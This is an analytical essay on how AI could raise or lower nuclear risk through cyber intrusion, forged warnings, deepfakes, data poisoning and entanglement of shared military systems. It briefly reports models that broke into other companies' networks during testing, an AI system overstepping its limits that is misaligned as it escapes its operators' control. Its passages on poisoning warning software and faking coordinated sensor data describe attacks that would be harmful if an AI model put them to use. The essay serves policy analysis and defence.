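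Any list of what AI can't do may soon be out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the faster rate, capabilities would grow nearly sixfold in a year, and the models AISI tested that spring were ahead of even that trend. These estimates measure hacking skill, not how quickly an attacker could gather intelligence on a secret network.

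### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI could also help an attacker by finding weaknesses in the cryptography that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

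Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Under the NSA's instructions, operators should list where they use public-key algorithms, which let parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

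Otto links the NSA's push to other recent Anthropic research, which slightly lowered confidence in the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that work.

US law counts systems for commanding military forces as national security systems, so the NSA's instruction to operators to remove certain algorithms applies to NC3. But Matishak and Martin report that none of those algorithms is currently approved for such systems, so NC3 equipment that follows the current rules should not depend on them. Breaking a cipher would also not get an attacker into a closed network, and a forged launch order would still have to match the sealed codes that crews hold.

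The danger to NC3 is therefore more likely to come through its suppliers. Some of the algorithms on the NSA's list are widely used to sign software, which lets a customer check that an update came from the manufacturer. If an attacker could forge a contractor's signature, a tampered update might pass that check, and a technician might then carry it across an air gap. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later, which could eventually expose designs and procedures even if no one can read the messages yet.

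### AI on the defending side

Defenders can also use AI. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is adding AI to NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear operations are a lower priority for its AI work than intelligence analysis and planning. The paper does not describe what these systems do or how well they work.

Defenders own the equipment, which gives them a large advantage that the cyber ranges do not measure. They can let an AI model examine the actual code, while an attacker has to guess at much of it. They can also run test attacks on exact copies without frightening a rival. If defenders use AI to find most of the flaws before an attacker does, NC3 could become more secure.

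Whether attackers using AI could get into protected nuclear systems depends on how quickly the military can fix the flaws AI finds. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, but they control modern software that they can update easily. NC3 includes equipment that engineers may be unable to patch, and engineers must make sure that a repair does not block a genuine order. After GAO reported in 2016 that NC3 still used floppy disks, the Air Force took three years to replace them. AI defenses would also add software to NC3 with broad access to the networks it protects, so Lin's warning about complexity applies to them too.

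## False warnings, shared military systems and human control

If a president believed a false warning and ordered a launch, the order would be valid and the crews would carry it out. An attacker could therefore contribute to nuclear use by causing a false warning, without controlling a weapon or forging a launch code.

### False alarms and faked ones

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber force showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters launched, missile crews went on higher alert, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Government Accountability Office later traced the alarm to test data that had got into the live warning system. Officers identified the alarm as false within minutes by checking with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch.

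The check worked because the false data had entered the computers that combined the sensors' reports, while the sensors still worked. In June 1980, a communications computer had a similar fault. It tested its lines by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and a failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts.

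An attacker who corrupted only NORAD's computers would face the same check. To pass it, he would also have to falsify the data at the satellite ground stations and the separate radar sites, so that the heat of each launch appeared first and radar tracks on matching paths followed minutes later. Crews at those sites can report by voice, so he would also have to falsify what their equipment showed or impersonate them. He would have to keep this up until the president decided.

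Some invented numbers show how much the second sensor matters. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in a million on an ordinary day and one in 1,000 on a day of severe crisis. Satellites and radar each have a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting an attack that isn't happening, their errors are independent, and they never miss a real attack. The table gives the chance that a reported attack is real.

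| | Only satellites have reported so far | Satellites and radar both report an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary day** | 0.1% | 50% |
| **Severe crisis** | 50% | 99.9% |

If a hacker controls the computer that merges the two streams, the radar's apparent agreement provides no further evidence that the warning is real, and an officer who trusts it will be far too confident. The table also shows that the same fake warning is much more believable during a crisis, so an attacker would wait for one.

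Two other false alarms show the limits of adding sensors. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. In 1995 Russian radar crews tracked a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The rocket was real, so another sensor would only have confirmed that it existed. Its path eventually showed that it was not heading for Russia.

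None of these alarms led to a launch, which is some evidence that the people and procedures are cautious. But no one was trying to fool the operators. Someone faking an attack could avoid the clues that showed these alarms were false, for example by showing hundreds of missiles instead of five.

### Deceiving people instead of sensors

Leaders also get information from phones, television and social media. Deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images fabricated with AI, could reach them that way without anyone breaking into NC3.

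Impersonators could raise false alarms before AI. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that the call had bypassed the usual checks and that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers on the messaging app Signal. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

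A deepfake also spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The video, which the investigative outlet Bellingcat examined, appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It drew around 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news organizations repeated the claim before fact-checkers showed that the video was fake. There is no public evidence that it changed a decision by either government. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire within days.

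A fake about nuclear weapons might have been more dangerous. On the last day of the fighting, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees the nuclear arsenal, and the defense minister then denied that any meeting was planned. Because these official statements conflicted, Indian leaders would have found it harder to dismiss a fabricated statement.

An adversary could also plant fake material in the data that AI tools summarize for nuclear decision-makers. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, discusses this risk on *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. He thinks scholars may worry about it too much, given how slowly AI is entering the work of informing those decision-makers. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear policy, adds on the same episode that AI can help detect fakes.

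Officials usually have hours or days to investigate a suspicious video but only minutes to assess a missile warning, so a deepfake is unlikely to cause a launch by itself. It could still convince leaders that a rival was preparing for war, which would make a false missile warning easier to believe. Those leaders would move from the top row of the table above toward the bottom one.

### The report about a Chinese ship

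In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship, as CNN first reported on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials then examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

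This was an error, and nobody is known to have tampered with the chatbot or its data. The analyst had asked the chatbot about the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which cites CNN. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That may overstate the danger, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest, but the operation would have brought the forces of two nuclear powers into direct confrontation.

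The case shows that a false AI-generated claim can set military forces moving even when people handle it along the way. An attacker who could plant such a claim would not need access to NC3. Officials found the error because they had time to go back to the evidence and because the claim concerned a cargo they could check. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* cites officials who told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, which is one reason such mistakes may recur.

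### AI inside the warning system

Between 2019 and 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published three volumes of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Contributors expected militaries to use AI to detect launches, track mobile missiles, protect networks, compare options for commanders and steer uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

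They also warned that an attacker could manipulate the data these systems depend on. In a method called data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples from which machine-learning software learns. This could train a missile-warning program to discard one kind of missile track as a false alarm. The program might pass every ordinary test and fail only when that track appeared. An attacker who couldn't reach the training data might still design an input that the finished program would misread. Developers have no training data from real nuclear attacks, so they have to rely on tests and simulations, which may not resemble a real attack.

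These forecasts have only partly come true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists and officials. It found that US missile warning still relied on rule-based AI, though the United States was probably exploring machine learning. Rule-based programs have no training data to poison, but false inputs can still mislead them. Much of the US system was too old to support newer AI, and participants knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add it.

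Machine learning is moving closer to being used in missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon has also announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. Agahi thinks such tools could catch false alarms by comparing a suspected launch with the heat of known missiles or by spotting a faulty sensor. They could also give an attacker another way to corrupt the combined data.

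In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that a military AI capability could destabilize deterrence even if it didn't work, as long as a rival believed it did. For example, if Russian leaders thought American AI could find their mobile missiles, they might disperse them or plan to fire sooner.

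That belief is easier to form now. McGuire says he is "profoundly worried" that AI will make submarines detectable and thinks planners can't count on them staying hidden for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doubts this will happen soon, but says even a 10 percent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. Public evidence can't settle the question, and a government that shares McGuire's fear may act on it before anyone finds a submarine. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also warned that states might wrongly assume a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automated launch system. No government is known to have put its nuclear forces on alert because of such a belief about AI.

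### When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

An attack on conventional forces could also look like preparation for a nuclear strike, as James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). American infrared satellites, for example, warn of a nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional missiles fired at ships and bases and help missile defenses respond.

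Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan, and Chinese hackers break into a ground station that handles data from these satellites. They may want to learn what the satellites can detect, or to blind them briefly so that China's conventional missiles get through.

American technicians find the intrusion. Code that copies data can often be adapted to disrupt it, so they can't tell whether the hackers are spying or preparing to cut off the warning of a nuclear attack. The president has to consider the worst case and orders bombers to disperse. Chinese leaders, who think they have attacked only a conventional target, see American nuclear forces getting ready for no reason they can understand. They put their own forces on alert, which seems to confirm the president's fear, even if neither side intends nuclear war.

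An AI agent could make the first step more likely by entering networks its operators did not choose. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing. A military agent looking for a way into a regional command might similarly reach a link that also carries nuclear orders.

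The counterargument is that sharing equipment discourages attacks. If China knows that blinding a satellite might bring a nuclear response, it has a strong reason to leave the satellite alone. A country might even share systems deliberately to protect its conventional forces. This works only if the attacker knows which systems have a nuclear role and believes that interfering with them is dangerous. But spies may think copying data carries little risk.

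A physical attack in the war in Ukraine provides some evidence about the risks to shared systems. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in the south of the country, that is part of Russia's nuclear early-warning system. A Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* that Russia used such radars to monitor Ukraine's military activity. The radar's nuclear role did not deter Ukraine, which counts against the idea that shared systems are safe from attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published policy allowed their use after attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate. Because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, Russian leaders had little reason to think it was preparing a nuclear strike. They might have reacted differently to an American attack on the same radar.

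### What governments have promised

The United States made its main commitment on AI in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human involved in every step essential to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this pledge the same year. Vaddi says a Pentagon spokesperson has since confirmed that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress has also restated the requirement while encouraging AI that combines sensor and intelligence data.

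In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi hesitates to call this statement an agreement, because it consists of matching language in two accounts of a meeting. He also calls it much simpler than the American pledge. It does not cover "informing" the decision, where AI is most likely to be used.

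Russia has not joined either statement. Its nuclear policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but the Perimeter retaliation system makes its position on automation harder to judge. India and Pakistan assign that decision to national command bodies. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This makes hacking North Korean NC3 especially risky, although the law leaves unclear whether a machine or an officer would start the strike.

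On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN record, and no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

| State | Joined a statement on human control | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 2022 and 2024 | Against |
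| **Britain** | 2022 | Against |
| **France** | 2022 | Against |
| **China** | 2024 | Abstained |
| **Russia** | Neither | Against |
| **India** | Neither | Abstained |
| **Pakistan** | Neither | Abstained |
| **Israel** | Neither | Against |
| **North Korea** | Neither | Against |

The record lists the states that voted against the resolution. The table's three abstentions are inferred from *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) by RSIS, a Singapore research school, which reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. Voting against it did not necessarily mean supporting automated launches, since three of the opponents had already promised human control. The resolution covers NC3 systems as a whole, while the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it does not bind states.

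The United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI that year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation feared "a global governance regime" for the technology.

### Whether a human in the loop is in control

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that these promises are insufficient. In the organization's September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she wrote that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments. AI might also speed up a crisis so much that people have to depend on it to keep up. A president could then be free to make the final decision but have only the information the software had selected.

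The Chinese ship report supports her concern. Biddle points out that the chatbot misled the military while working "under direct human supervision". The Federation of American Scientists workshop also discussed research showing that people sometimes follow a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to.

The best reply is that presidents have always depended on machines for nuclear warnings. No president can personally interpret radar signals, and refusing to use AI would not remove the computers already in the system. Vaddi thinks AI could detect an attack faster and give the president more time and better information. McGuire wants the decision to use nuclear weapons to stay with the president, but calls excluding AI from NC3 altogether "profoundly wrong". If AI filters out a false alarm that would have fooled a tired officer, the president has more control over the outcome.

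This reply is convincing when people can check the AI's conclusions against other evidence in the time available. It is weaker when the same software combines the sensor data, judges the threat and recommends a response, because an error or a hack could then affect everything the president sees. In 1979 officers could still call the individual sensor sites. AI that saves five minutes would help if officers used the time to make such calls, but not if commanders came to expect a decision five minutes sooner.

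Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its nuclear systems might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. She wants the reviews to cover AI in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations as well as in NC3 itself. Reviewers would also have to question older assumptions, such as the belief that engineers can fully test a system before using it. They could, for example, have officers' own AI tools produce a false warning, then check whether the officers can get the original satellite and radar data in time to reject it.
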